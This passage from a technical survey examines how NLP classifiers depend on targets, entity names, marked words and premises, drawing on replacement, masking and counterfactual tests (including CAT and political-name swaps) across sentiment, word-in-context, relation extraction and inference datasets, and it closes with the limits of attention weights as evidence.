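The example doesn't prove the explanation. In the training data, 60% of the restaurant examples are positive and 18% neutral, so a classifier that finds no opinion might predict "positive" whatever the aspect is. Replacing "Desserts" with a less appealing noun would help to decide between the two explanations. Another of the paper's examples, "There was only one waiter for the whole restaurant upstairs", is labelled neutral for the waiter, but BERT classified it as negative, as many readers would.

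Cao and colleagues replaced the aspect word with the same placeholder in both the review and the target slot. BERT's accuracy fell from 84.46% to 81.77% on restaurants and from 78.99% to 75.47% on laptops. If the aspect words' own sentiment had mainly misled BERT, removing them should have raised accuracy. But the unfamiliar placeholder could have caused some or all of the drop. Their own model, which is trained on both versions of each sentence to represent them similarly, lost only 0.45 and 1.11 points.

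The placeholder hides the meaning of the aspect word, which matters little for most reviews, but still shows where the word stood. None of these drops therefore measures how much it helps to know which aspect to judge.

Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025) ran a much larger replacement test in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, looking for sentiment carried by politicians' names. They chose 450 sentences from news reports in which one politician's name can replace another's without making the sentence false or ungrammatical. One such sentence says that someone helped to solve a conflict despite limited means, which is favourable whoever is named. They inserted each of 1,319 names into every sentence and gave the results to seven large language models in six languages, producing nearly 25 million predictions.

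For each sentence they computed the entropy of the predicted labels,

H = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

where pₖ is the share of names for which the model predicted label k. H is 0 if every name gets the same label. If nine tenths of the names get "neutral" and one tenth "negative", it is 0.47 bits. The average over the 450 sentences was above 0 for all 42 combinations of model and language. Politicians of the left and centre tended to get more positive labels and those of the far right more negative ones, and the larger models showed this more strongly than smaller ones of the same family.

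The correct label never changes here, so every prediction that changes with the name counts against the model, unlike in Li and Scarton's swaps.

Replacing the politicians with plausible fictional people made the models more consistent and in most cases slightly more accurate. This supports the explanation that the models associate particular politicians with a sentiment. Some inconsistency remained, so these associations are probably not its only cause.

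### Marking where the target is

The placeholder that Cao and colleagues used had a large effect on one type of network, AEN, which encodes the review and the aspect separately before combining them. After training with their method, AEN had a robustness score on restaurants of 26.6 with the actual aspect word and 60.0 with the placeholder. On laptops the scores were 37.2 and 57.9. This is probably because the placeholder marks where the aspect is in the review, which AEN otherwise has to find by matching the words.

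Mutlu and Özgür (2022), in *A Dataset and BERT-based Models for Targeted Sentiment Analysis on Turkish Texts*, tested marking the target's position while leaving the word in the text. They collected 3,952 Turkish tweets that mention one of six well-known brands and labelled each tweet for its overall sentiment and its sentiment towards the brand. The two labels differ in 21% of the tweets. One user wrote that WhatsApp had crashed and that it was a relief to be rid of the notifications, which is positive overall but negative about WhatsApp.

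A Turkish BERT trained on the brand labels, with no indication of which word was the target, had a macro-F1 of 0.610. Adding a marker before and after the brand name raised this to 0.659. The best version, which also based its prediction on the vectors of the marked words instead of the CLS vector, reached 0.669.

If the markers help BERT separate the sentiment about the brand from the overall sentiment, they should help most on the tweets where the two differ. The score on these tweets rose from 0.401 to 0.428 with the markers alone, a smaller gain than over all tweets. A version that classified from the vector of the first marker reached 0.459, a larger gain than it made over all tweets. The test set may contain only about 170 tweets of this kind, so neither difference is very reliable.

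The classifier without markers could also learn to identify the target, because the data had only six brands and one target per tweet. Markers would probably help more in a dataset like MAMS, where each sentence contains several possible targets and nothing else in the sentence shows which one the label is about.

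## Word sense and relation classification: tests where the marked words are hidden

Mutlu and Özgür left the brand's name in the tweet and added markers to show where it was. Masking experiments on two other tasks instead hide the marked words but leave a token in their place, so the classifier still receives the target's position. In the first task, the classifier compares a word's meaning across two sentences, and hiding the word lowers BERT's score by less than 3 points. In the second, it identifies the relation between two names, and hiding the names lowers BERT's score by about 11 points.

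### One word in two sentences

In the word-in-context task (WiC), the input is two sentences that contain the same marked word. The label is "true" if the word has the same meaning in both and "false" otherwise. For example, the pair "Room and board" and "He nailed boards across the windows" is labeled "false" for "board".

In *Context vs Target Word*, Liu, McCarthy and Korhonen (2021) fine-tuned BERT on the complete sentences, on the sentences with the marked word replaced by a mask token, and on the marked word alone. They also trained a version with everything masked, which could learn only how common each label is. For comparison, native English speakers labelled four sets of 100 pairs with the marked word hidden. The table gives accuracies in percent, including DeBERTa's.

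| Input | People | BERT | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete sentences | 80 | 69.0 | 70.4 |
| Marked word hidden | 61 | 66.4 | 69.6 |

When the marked word was hidden, people's scores fell by 19 points, BERT's by 2.7 and DeBERTa's by 0.7. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models learn spurious correlations from the context.

One of their examples pairs "Google represents a new breed of entrepreneurs" with "The breed of tulip". The correct label is "false", because "breed" means a kind of person in the first and a variety of plant in the second. With the word hidden, one annotator guessed that it was "type", which means the same in both sentences, and answered "true". That guess is reasonable, so the correct label depends on the hidden word. BERT answered "false" even with the word hidden, perhaps because pairs of sentences on such different subjects usually have that label.

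Liu and colleagues then put "type" into the sentences, and BERT still predicted "false". They ran this replacement test on 11 pairs for which an annotator's guess changed the correct label, and BERT's prediction did not change for 7 of them. With so few pairs, the true rate could be from about 31% to 89%. The 11 pairs also came from cases where BERT had matched the dataset's label with the word hidden, and we would expect it to depend most on context in those cases.

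The comparison with people is uneven. BERT had trained on labelled pairs with the word hidden, whereas the annotators had two worked examples in their instructions. The instructions also told them to write "t" (true) if they couldn't decide, which turns uncertainty into errors on "false" pairs. BERT was also pre-trained partly by predicting hidden tokens, so it may often recover "board" from "Room and". The published version, *Measuring Context-Word Biases in Lexical Semantic Datasets* (2022), extends the comparison to four datasets. On all four, people depended more than the models did on having both the word and the context.

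Disagreement about the labels also limits how much a model can gain from seeing the marked word. In *WiC is Not WSD*, Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues (2026) tested six open language models on a new set of 1,185 pairs with nothing hidden. The models averaged 67.7% accuracy, or 71.9% when the prompt listed the word's possible senses. In many of the errors, the models drew finer distinctions than the annotators had, for example between a sports club and a club with an administrative role. If some labels depend on how finely the annotators happened to separate senses, even a model that uses the marked word well will gain little from it.

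### The same word under different tasks

To compare datasets, Liu and colleagues compute how much of what a model learns from the full input it can also learn from one part:

(C − L) / (F − L)

F is the score with the full input, C is the score with only the context, and L is the score with everything masked. Replacing C with the score for the word alone gives the ratio for the word. If L is 50% for WiC, the context ratio is 0.86 for BERT and 0.37 for people.

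The table gives ratios averaged over three training runs and measured on validation data. Word sense disambiguation and sense retrieval use the same sentences, from a text collection labelled with senses from the dictionary WordNet. In disambiguation the model chooses among the senses of the marked word, and in retrieval it searches the entire dictionary. AM²iCo pairs English sentences with Chinese ones and includes examples designed to make models fail if they use only one part of the input. In COMETA the model must find the entry in a medical vocabulary that matches a phrase in a Reddit post.

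| Dataset or task | Context alone | Marked word alone |
|---|---|---|
| WiC | 1.06 | 0.47 |
| Word sense disambiguation | 0.87 | 0.35 |
| AM²iCo | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Sense retrieval | 0.24 | 0.65 |
| COMETA | 0.03 | 1.02 |

Hiding the word lowers the score slightly in disambiguation and removes most of it in retrieval, although the sentences are the same. This is probably because disambiguation offers only the senses of "art", a list that nearly reveals the hidden word, while retrieval searches the whole of WordNet. The two tasks also use different arrangements of BERT, which could explain part of the difference.

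In COMETA the phrase nearly always determines the answer, so the context adds almost nothing, and it can even cause errors. On a similar medical dataset, a classifier that had to link the orchid name "Miltoniopsis" chose the entry for "Miltonia", another orchid named in the same sentence. It chose correctly when it was given the name alone.

A dataset can also make the word informative by accident. In the German part of XL-WiC, a multilingual version of WiC, a given word has the same label in 94% of its contexts on average. A model given only the word therefore reaches a ratio of 0.90, even though the word doesn't logically determine whether two uses of it have the same meaning.

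### Names and types in relation classification

A relation classifier receives a sentence with two marked entities, the subject and the object, and outputs the relation the sentence states between them. In *Learning from Context or Names?*, Peng, Gao and colleagues (2020) trained BERT on five versions of the input from TACRED, a dataset of 106,264 examples in which 79.5% have the label "no relation" and the rest have one of 41 relations. The table shows part of one sentence in each version, where "she" is the subject, "Washington" is the object and the correct label is "state of birth".

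| Input | Example | BERT's micro-F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Context and names | she was born in Washington state | 68.3 |
| Context and types | PERSON was born in STATE state | 68.6 |
| Context only | SUBJECT was born in OBJECT state | 57.0 |
| Names only | she, Washington | 46.6 |
| Types only | PERSON, STATE | 27.7 |

Micro-F1 pools the predictions for all the relations before computing precision and recall. "No relation" doesn't count as a relation, so a classifier that always chose it would score zero.

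Hiding the names lowers the score by 11.3 points, and supplying their types restores it. A name like "Washington" indicates the object's type, and it may also bring in what the classifier has learned about Washington in particular. Replacing the name with its type keeps the type information and removes the rest. Since the score doesn't fall after this replacement, most of what the names add to the context must be information about type.

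In the example, memorisation caused an error. BERT predicted "state of residence" when given the names but not when given the types. Peng and colleagues point out that "Washington" occurred in the training data only with that relation.

Types help so much because each TACRED relation applies only to a specific type of subject and object, as *Re-TACRED* (2021) explains. The subject is always a person or an organisation, and the object has one of 17 types. Once the context shows that a person lives somewhere, the type of the place determines whether the relation is city, state or country of residence. In a sentence about a soldier's transfer to "Camp Hope, Iraq", the classifier without names predicted "state or province of residence" instead of "country of residence", and a reader who couldn't see "Iraq" might have made the same mistake. Types alone give poor scores because they don't show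 whether the sentence states any relation.

Peng and colleagues examined a tenth of the errors that BERT made only when the names were hidden. After they excluded wrongly labelled examples, 27% of the sentences had become ambiguous, as with Iraq, and in 31% even a person would have struggled to identify the relation. In the other 42%, the context stated the relation clearly but BERT missed it. They suspect that the ordinary classifier gets such sentences right by using shallow cues in the names.

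### What the type condition leaves out

The wording of a name can also be a clue, separate from the entity's type and any memorised facts about it. In one sentence, the Dutch foreign ministry identified a boy as "Ruben" and Dutch media called him "Ruben van Assouw". The correct relation is "alternate names", and the repeated first name is a strong clue to it. Replacing both names with PERSON removes the repetition, and BERT then answered "no relation".

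The types also come from TACRED's own annotations, so a classifier given types doesn't have to infer them, which could offset a loss from missing names. Zhou and Chen (2021), in *An Improved Baseline for Sentence-level Relation Extraction*, separated the two effects by adding a condition with both names and types. The smaller BERT's median score over five runs was 69.6 with types, 68.4 with names and 71.5 with both. Adding names therefore raised the score by about 2 points when the classifier already had the types.

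Zhou and Chen's results for the larger RoBERTa are very different, at 60.9 with types and 70.7 with names. They attribute the low score to the new tokens that stand for the types, whose vectors start out random. Writing the types in ordinary words next to the names gave 74.6, while using new tokens for the types next to the names gave 71.0. Unfamiliar tokens can apparently lower a score even when the model has been trained with them.

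Labelling errors may exaggerate the value of types as well. Adding types to the names raised BERT's score by 3.1 points on TACRED but by only 0.2 points, from 87.7 to 87.9, on Re-TACRED, a relabelled version. Zhou and Chen suggest that the wrong labels in TACRED tend to match the relations one would expect from the entities' types and names.

### Exchanging names in a trained classifier

Even if types can replace names, a classifier trained on names may still use what it has memorised about them. In Peng and colleagues' experiment, classifiers scored 19 points higher with names alone than with types alone, so names give a classifier something to memorise beyond their types. Earlier, *More Data, More Relations, More Context and More Openness* (2020) found that classifiers sometimes did better with names alone than with the text when the names were hidden. Peng and colleagues found the same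 when they trained BERT on only 1% of the TACRED training data. It scored 22.0 with names alone and 16.7 with context alone.

In *How Fragile is Relation Extraction under Entity Replacements?*, Wang, Hooi and colleagues (2023) replaced the names of people and organisations with others of the same type, which should leave the correct relation unchanged. The F1 of LUKE, a transformer with extra pre-training on entities, fell from 72.7 to 45.0, and that of a RoBERTa classifier built by Zhou and Chen fell from 74.6 to 49.3. LUKE no longer identified Oklahoma as the place of a killing when the victim's name was changed from Carol Daniels to Mao Weiming.

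These are close to worst-case results, because Wang and colleagues kept replacing the names in any example that the model still got right, for up to 200 rounds. LUKE lost 38% of its score. If each correct prediction had the same small chance p of failing in every round, the share lost would be

1 − (1 − p)²⁰⁰

which reaches 38% when p is only 0.24%. In reality some predictions are much more fragile than others, but a single random swap would probably do far less damage than the headline drop suggests.

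These swaps would not affect a classifier that used only the types. They changed the scores of LUKE and RoBERTa versions trained on types without names by at most one point. The ordinary classifiers evidently rely on particular names, even though BERT reaches the same score with types instead.

*A Variational Approach for Mitigating Entity Bias in Relation Extraction* (2025) describes this kind of masking as a way to make models focus on the context. It hurt performance in Wang and colleagues' tests, where the version of LUKE trained on types scored only 44.9 on the original data. It also doesn't prevent the classifier from relying too heavily on the types. *Entity or Relation Embeddings?* (2023) describes a classifier that, given a person and a place, often predicted that the person lived there when nothing in the sentence indicated this. Swapping names for others of the same type can't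 detect this error.

Recent tests on language models without task-specific training give no clear pattern. In *Analysis of Inverse Relation Directionality in Large Language Models*, Efeoglu and Paschke (2026) asked five small open models to choose between a relation, its inverse and an unrelated one. On one set of questions, Qwen2.5-7B had a macro-F1 of 69.6 with the original names, 14.4 with invented names and 53.4 with the placeholders XXX and YYY. Invented names and placeholders both remove knowledge about real people, so the loss of that knowledge can't explain why invented names lowered the score more. On another set, placeholders raised the score of Flan-T5 XL from 40.2 to 49.3.

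Some of the labels also look doubtful. For a sentence about Niels Bohr and his son Aage, the expected relation from Aage to Niels Bohr is "child", but according to the description given with that option, the object is the subject's child. A model that followed the description would choose "father" and be marked wrong.

### Why the drops differ in size

The drops of 2.7 points on WiC and 11.3 on TACRED are less different than they seem, because the two scores have different floors. Guessing gets about half of the WiC pairs right, while always answering "no relation" scores zero on TACRED. By the ratio that Liu and colleagues use, BERT keeps 86% of its gain over the floor on WiC when the marked word is hidden and 83% on TACRED when the names are hidden (57.0 / 68.3). For stance on SemEval-2016, Kaushal and colleagues' figures give 82% if the floor is the accuracy of always choosing the most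 common label. On tWT–WT, where they made the labels depend on the target, the ratio is only about 15%, with random guessing as the floor. The scores are based on different measures, so the percentages are only roughly comparable.

In the other relation datasets, the effect of hiding the names depends greatly on what information they would have added. The table gives BERT's scores in percent, as accuracy for Wiki80 and micro-F1 for the others.

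| Dataset | Context and names | Context only | Names only |
|---|---|---|---|
| TACRED | 68.3 | 57.0 | 46.6 |
| SemEval-2010 | 87.1 | 79.8 | 67.7 |
| Wiki80 | 91.3 | 81.0 | 78.1 |
| ChemProt | 79.2 | 77.7 | 46.3 |

Every pair in ChemProt consists of a chemical and a protein, so a name's type can't help to choose the relation between them, and hiding the names lowers the score by only 1.5 points. A version of BERT with extra pre-training on relations scored slightly higher without the names (79.8) than with them (79.6).

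## Language inference: a premise that could be ignored

In natural language inference, the label is "entailment" if the hypothesis must be true given the premise, "contradiction" if it must be false, and "neutral" if it could be either. The premise is like the target in stance detection, because a hypothesis has no correct label without it. Even so, models given only the hypothesis can often predict the label. Researchers have also tested whether trained classifiers use the premise by changing it.

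### What hypotheses give away

The main dataset in this work is SNLI, which has about 570,000 pairs. Crowd workers read a photo caption as the premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. Their instructions gave the example "Two dogs are running through a field", with the hypotheses "There are animals outdoors" (entailment), "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" (neutral) and "The pets are sitting on a couch" (contradiction). Workers wrote the hypotheses for MultiNLI (MNLI) in the same way, but from more varied premises, such as fiction and telephone conversations.

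In 2018, three papers reported results on SNLI for models that saw only the hypothesis, not the premise. Always guessing the most common label scores 34.3% on this dataset. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, reached 67.0% with a simple text classifier, and about 53% on MNLI. Tsuchiya (2018), in *Performance Impact Caused by Hidden Bias of Training Data*, reached 63.3% on SNLI with a bag-of-words model. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, reached 69.0%. They tested ten datasets and did better than guessing the most common label on six. On one of those six, their model scored 86.6% without the premise, higher than the best published result with the premise, 80.6%.

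The clues come from how people write hypotheses when asked to fit a given label. Gururangan and colleagues found that "nobody", "sleeping" and "cat" are associated with contradiction. Saying that someone is sleeping contradicts almost any activity in a caption, and "cat" probably appears because many of the photos show dogs. Entailed hypotheses tend to be short and general, while neutral ones add a detail or a purpose, like the stick in the example.

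Hypotheses written by language models contain similar clues. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, gave three models the SNLI instructions. Given only the hypothesis, BERT scored 86% to 96% on the models' hypotheses, compared with 72% on those written by people. The phrase "swimming in a pool" occurs in more than 10,000 of the contradictions GPT-4 wrote.

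Gururangan and colleagues also tested three networks that receive both the premise and the hypothesis. They called a test example easy if their hypothesis-only classifier got it right and hard if it didn't. The best of the three networks scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI examples and 72.7% on the hard ones, and the researchers concluded that such models rely heavily on clues in the hypothesis. But to reach 72.7%, the network must also have used the premise or found clues that the hypothesis-only classifier missed, because copying that classifier's answers would score 0% on the hard examples.

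The gap between full and partial input also depends on the test set. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) introduced a dataset of hypotheses that people wrote to mislead existing models. It reports results for two RoBERTa models trained on this data. On the second of the three test sets, the model given the premise scored 43.3% and the model given only the hypothesis scored 42.6%. On MNLI, the same models scored 86.3% and 51.9%, so the full-input model doesn't ignore premises in general. The 0.7-point gap arose because the test examples were too hard for the model to gain much from the premises.

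### Trained models with uninformative premises

Tsuchiya also hid the premises from two older trained networks by replacing each word in the premises with the symbol for an unknown word. Accuracy fell from 76.8% to 54.1% for one network and from 81.4% to 48.6% for the other. On the examples that a hypothesis-only model could solve, they still scored 66.0% and 56.7%. Tsuchiya concluded that on these examples the networks were predicting labels from the hypothesis rather than doing inference. But they had scored 87.8% and 90.1% on the same examples with the premises visible, so hiding the premises changed at least 22% and 33% of their predictions on these examples.

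*Don't Learn, Ground* (Ignatev, Santeer and colleagues, 2025) replaced every premise with the sentence "Something is happening" rather than a blank, and scored RoBERTa against the original labels. Its accuracy fell from 98.9% to 51.4% on 276 easy SNLI examples and from 83.1% to 28.1% on 285 hard ones. With such a vague premise the right answer is nearly always "neutral", and always answering "neutral" would score about 33% against the original labels. RoBERTa scored well above that on the easy examples, so it probably still followed clues in some of their hypotheses.

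The 23-point difference between easy and hard examples measures how well clues in the hypothesis work when the premise contains no useful information. Ignatev and colleagues take it as a measure of how often a model predicts from the hypothesis alone, but a model may use those clues only when the premise doesn't help. At least 47% of RoBERTa's predictions on easy examples changed when the premise changed, so it had used more than the hypothesis for those.

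### Editing the premise so that the label changes

Srikanth and Rudinger fine-tuned the smaller RoBERTa with and without premises. It scored 0.91 on SNLI with them and 0.70 without. They then tested the full-input model on 600 edited examples, half from SNLI. They chose examples that either the hypothesis-only RoBERTa or a simple word-counting model had labelled correctly, since these were likely to contain clues to the label. One author rewrote each premise so that the unchanged hypothesis had a different label.

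In one original premise, a girl walks an ox through a green field, which contradicts the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert." In the edited premise, she sits on the ox as it carries her through the Sahara, so the label becomes "entailment". A model that relied only on the hypothesis would still predict "contradiction".

The table gives the full-input model's accuracy on the edited SNLI examples, with 50 examples for each change of label.

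| Original label | Changed to entailment | Changed to neutral | Changed to contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | – | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Neutral | 0.42 | – | 0.78 |
| Contradiction | 0.90 | 0.78 | – |

The other 300 examples come from a related task, in which a third sentence makes a neutral hypothesis more or less likely. For example, if a man is sitting in a dim restaurant, learning that he is browsing a menu makes it less likely that he is eating. Srikanth and Rudinger edited the hypothesis and kept the third sentence, and RoBERTa scored 0.75 and 0.76 in the two directions.

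These scores are high for such a test, because a model that always repeated the label suggested by the unchanged sentence would get almost everything wrong. The word-counting model scored only 16% on the SNLI part. People didn't agree perfectly either. When a second author labelled the edited pairs without seeing the intended answers, kappa was 0.78 for SNLI, which corresponds to agreement on about 85% of the pairs if the three labels were equally common.

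Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that the models learn to use the premise, "consistently achieving above 70% accuracy". The accuracy figure holds for five of the six SNLI directions but not for neutral to entailment, where RoBERTa got only 21 of 50 right. Sampling error can't easily explain this, since the 95% interval for 21 out of 50 is about 29% to 56%. The scores are also the best of five training runs, so a typical run may have done somewhat worse.

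RoBERTa scored 0.90 when the original label was "contradiction", so it isn't generally bad at recognising entailment. It seems to have difficulty with hypotheses that people wrote to be neutral. Srikanth and Rudinger report that much of the model's probability stayed on "neutral" after these edits. The added details in such hypotheses may be so strongly associated with "neutral" that they outweigh the new premise. Or these entailments may be harder to recognise, because the premise has to support every added detail. Either way, the paper's title, which says that models can ignore context "but they don't", is too strong. Srikanth and Rudinger's claim in the text, that models overcome the clues in many cases but not all, fits the results.

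Another set of edited examples supports this weaker claim. *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019) introduced SNLI examples in which people had revised either the premise or the hypothesis to change the label. Each hypothesis in the revised-premise set appears with two premises and two labels, so a model that ignores the premise can't score above 50%. According to *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2020), BERT trained on ordinary SNLI examples scored 66.9% on this set, well above 50% but well below its 90% on ordinary test examples.

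### The Counterfactual Attentiveness Test

Elazar and colleagues call their automated replacement test the Counterfactual Attentiveness Test (CAT). For language inference, it takes examples that the model labeled "entailment" or "contradiction", replaces each premise with a random one, and measures how often the prediction changes. For instance, the premise "The other men shuffled" entails the hypothesis "The other men were shuffled around". If "The dog barked" replaces the premise, the correct label is "neutral", and a model that still predicts "entailment" must be getting that answer from the hypothesis.

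Elazar and colleagues ran the test on several other datasets. RTE and WANLI are also language inference datasets. In QQP and PAWS, the model decides whether two questions or sentences mean the same thing, so unrelated pairs count as "not a paraphrase". In SQuAD2.0, the model answers a question from a passage, and the default is "no answer". The table gives results for the smaller BERT, in percent.

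| Dataset | Commonest label | Partial input | Full input | Predictions changed in CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 52.7 | 56.0 | 65.3 | 99.8 |
| WANLI | 48.3 | 50.8 | 68.6 | 97.8 |
| MNLI | 35.4 | 56.6 | 83.5 | 74.6 |
| PAWS | 55.8 | 56.6 | 90.7 | 99.3 |
| QQP | 63.2 | 77.9 | 91.0 | 99.9 |
| SQuAD2.0 | 33.4 | 95.6 | 74.1 | 98.0 |

On MNLI, BERT kept its answer for a quarter of the mismatched pairs. Replacements that left the original label correct can't account for this. Elazar and colleagues checked 50 MNLI pairs by hand, and the label should have changed in all of them, so the true rate of such replacements is probably below 6%.

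A model can depend on both inputs even if one alone predicts the labels well. All twelve text models that Elazar and colleagues fine-tuned on SQuAD2.0 changed more than 97% of their answers, although models given only the question scored 93.5% to 98.5%. However, those question-only models also received a random passage into which the experimenters had inserted the correct answer. An answer that doesn't fit its surroundings may be easy to find, which would explain how BERT scored higher with "partial" input (95.6%) than with the real passage (74.1%). QQP provides cleaner evidence. Using one question alone gives a score almost 15 points above that of always predicting the most common label, yet BERT changed 99.9% of its predictions when the pair no longer matched.

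Elazar and colleagues describe models trained on MNLI as inattentive, whereas Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that models use the premise. Yet the smaller RoBERTa changed 73.4% of its predictions on MNLI in the first study, and its accuracy in the second averaged 73.3% over the six kinds of edited SNLI example. The match is partly a coincidence, since the measures and datasets differ, but both results suggest that the model usually uses the premise and sometimes fails to when it should.

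### Better reliance at the same accuracy

Elazar and colleagues then trained T5-large, another transformer, on mismatched pairs as well as ordinary ones. For every MNLI training example labelled "entailment" or "contradiction", they added a copy with a random premise and the label "neutral". This raised the share of predictions that changed in CAT from 71.5% to 99.7%, while accuracy on the ordinary MNLI examples stayed at 89.3%.

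To see how one can change without the other, let f(x₁, x₂) be the model's prediction for premise x₁ and hypothesis x₂, and y the correct label. Then

accuracy = P( f(x₁, x₂) = y )

CAT score = P( f(x₁′, x₂) ≠ f(x₁, x₂), given f(x₁, x₂) ≠ neutral )

where x₁′ is a premise from another example. Accuracy depends only on what the model does with matching pairs. The second formula also includes its response to mismatched pairs, which the ordinary test set doesn't contain. Training can change that response and leave the predictions for matching pairs as they were. Two models with the same accuracy can therefore rely on the premise to very different degrees.

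In the other results, too, higher accuracy did not always mean greater reliance on the premise. BERT was only 65.3% accurate on RTE but changed nearly every prediction when the premise changed. On MNLI, the larger version was more accurate than the smaller one in all six model families, but in five of them it kept more of its answers after the premise swap. BERT-large, for example, had 86.3% accuracy and a CAT score of 64.3%, compared with 83.5% and 74.6% for the smaller BERT.

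GPT-3, which was given labelled examples in its prompt instead of being fine-tuned, showed a similar pattern. With nine examples, its MNLI accuracy rose from 53.7% to 77.4%, while the share of changed predictions fell from 92.9% to 62.0%. Adding mismatched pairs to the prompt raised the CAT score by 10.5 points but lowered accuracy by 11 points. Elazar and colleagues also tried adding extra "neutral" examples with matching premises, which raised the CAT score by only 3.1 points, so most of the 10.5-point gain didn't come from "neutral" being more common in the prompt.

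The retrained T5-large may have reached its near-perfect score through only shallow use of the premise. It was trained on the same kind of pair that CAT uses, and could have learned to answer "neutral" whenever two sentences have little in common. Srikanth and Rudinger's edited examples would better test whether it had learned more than that.

### What the test can miss

Random pairs rarely share many words, so a model can do well on CAT by checking for word overlap. Ignatev and colleagues tested RoBERTa on 200 pairs where overlap doesn't help. For example, "The girl who greets the dog laughs" entails that the girl laughs but not that the dog laughs, although the premise contains every word of both hypotheses. RoBERTa got 65.5% right, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

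CAT also leaves out every example for which the model first predicts "neutral", since the correct label would usually stay the same. But models can rely on clues in those examples too. RoBERTa's worst result in Srikanth and Rudinger's experiments came from originally neutral hypotheses, and CAT would have skipped most of those cases.

Some swaps don't produce the label the test assumes. Elazar and colleagues excluded SNLI because "neutral" was correct for only 70% of the 50 swapped pairs they checked. SNLI treats both sentences as descriptions of the same scene, so a man pointing at a chalkboard contradicts a person hiking over rough ground. A hypothesis that was a contradiction before the swap may well remain one.

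Replacing a premise with a closely matched sentence does not always remove the entailment. In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) kept the names in each premise and replaced only the phrase that relates them. In a manual check, 86.6% of the new premises did not entail the hypothesis, 9.6% still did, and the rest were unclear.

Their results also show that factors other than clues in the dataset can lead a model to keep its answer. They asked three language models, including GPT-3.5, whether each hypothesis was true on its own. When a model answered that it was, the model was about twice as likely to say wrongly that a random premise entailed the hypothesis. These models had seen only four labelled examples, so the error probably came from facts learned in pre-training.

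Conversely, a model that wasn't trained on a dataset may not have learned its clues. *SEA-NLI* (2026) reports F1 scores of 21% to 29% for two large language models given only the hypotheses of a new dataset about Southeast Asian cultures. It treats scores below 33.3% as evidence that the dataset is robust against simple clues. But if the three labels are equally common and F1 is averaged over them, a model that always answers "neutral", which is reasonable without a premise, scores 16.7%. Unless the two models were trained on SEA-NLI hypotheses, their low scores don't show how well a model trained on the hypotheses alone could do.

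### Adapting the test to stance and aspects

An experimenter could apply CAT to stance by keeping the tweet and drawing another target at random. But stance datasets often have only a few targets, so some draws would return the original one. With three equally common targets, a third of them would. The experimenter would have to exclude these draws and then work out the correct label for each new pair, because the targets in a dataset tend to be related and "neither" is a safe default only for unrelated ones, such as the mismatched mergers in tWT–WT.

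If the correct label changes in only a share v of the swaps, a perfect classifier will change its prediction in only that share, so it should score v, not 100%. Annotators could estimate v from a sample, but it would be better to label all the swapped pairs and count how often the classifier gives the correct new label.

Word overlap would be a problem here, as in tWT–WT. The most useful tweets would name two possible targets and take a different stance on each, or name neither the old target nor the new one. The experimenter would also need a separate test for "neither" predictions. This matters especially for rumours, where Li and Scarton swapped the source tweets. In RumourEval 2019 the most common label, "comment", makes up 81% of the test set, so a test that left out comments could cover less than a fifth of a typical classifier's predictions.

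In aspect-based sentiment analysis, a randomly chosen aspect usually has no correct label. If "battery life" replaces "fajitas" as the target for a restaurant review, "neutral" isn't right, because it means the reviewer mentions the aspect without a positive or negative opinion. The replacement should come from the same sentence, and MAMS already provides labelled sentences for this. An experimenter could leave the sentence unchanged, change the target to an aspect with a different sentiment, and count how often the classifier labels both aspects correctly.

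## What attention weights show about the inputs a model depends on

Replacement tests such as CAT measure reliance from outside the network, but Garg and Caragea attribute the small drops they found to the target getting too little attention inside it. Attention weights are easy to obtain, since BERT computes them in every run, but they can be a poor guide to reliance. When Elazar and colleagues swapped the premises in RTE, BERT changed 99.8% of its predictions. Yet *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (2019) reports that in the last layer of a BERT model fine-tuned on RTE, the CLS token gives its largest attention weights to punctuation.

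### Weight, length and direction

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write the output of an attention head for token i as

yᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ f(xⱼ), with f(x) = (xWⱽ + bⱽ)Wᴼ

Here xⱼ is the vector of token j as it enters the layer. Wⱽ and bⱽ turn it into the token's value vector, and Wᴼ converts the result back to the size used by the rest of the network. The attention weight aᵢⱼ scales the transformed vector f(xⱼ), so the size of token j's contribution depends on both the weight and the length of f(xⱼ). A weight of 0.6 on a vector of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.06, while a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 2 adds one of length 0.2, more than three times as long.

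Direction matters too, because vectors that point in opposite directions cancel. Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, combine all three factors in one number:

cᵢⱼ = aᵢⱼ × (‖f(xⱼ)‖ / ‖yᵢ‖) × cos(yᵢ, f(xⱼ))

The double bars stand for length. The cosine is 1 if the token's vector points the same way as the head's output, 0 if the two are at right angles, and negative if the angle between them is larger. The formula equals yᵢ·aᵢⱼf(xⱼ) / ‖yᵢ‖². Since the terms aᵢⱼf(xⱼ) add up to yᵢ, the contributions of all tokens add up to yᵢ·yᵢ / ‖yᵢ‖², which is 1.

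If a head gives three tokens the weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their transformed vectors are (0.1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 2), the output is (0.06, 0.5). The token with the largest weight contributes only 1.4% of that output, while the other two contribute 59.1% and 39.4%.

### Routes through other tokens

Even an exact account of one head would miss information about the target that reaches CLS through other tokens. In the tweet that calls Jeb Bush the only sane candidate, the target is Trump. If the tweet's word "Bush" gives 30% of its attention to "Trump" in the target slot in layer 4, and CLS gives 20% of its attention to "Bush" and 1% to "Trump" in layer 9, then the product of the weights on the route through "Bush" is 6%, six times the direct weight.

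Products of attention weights along a route are only a rough guide. They leave out the length and direction of the vectors, the feed-forward networks, and the addition of each layer's output to its input. There are also far too many routes to inspect one by one. In an input of 30 tokens, information from a target token could be at any of 30 positions after each of the first eleven layers, which gives 30¹¹, or about 18 million billion, routes to CLS, without counting the separate heads.

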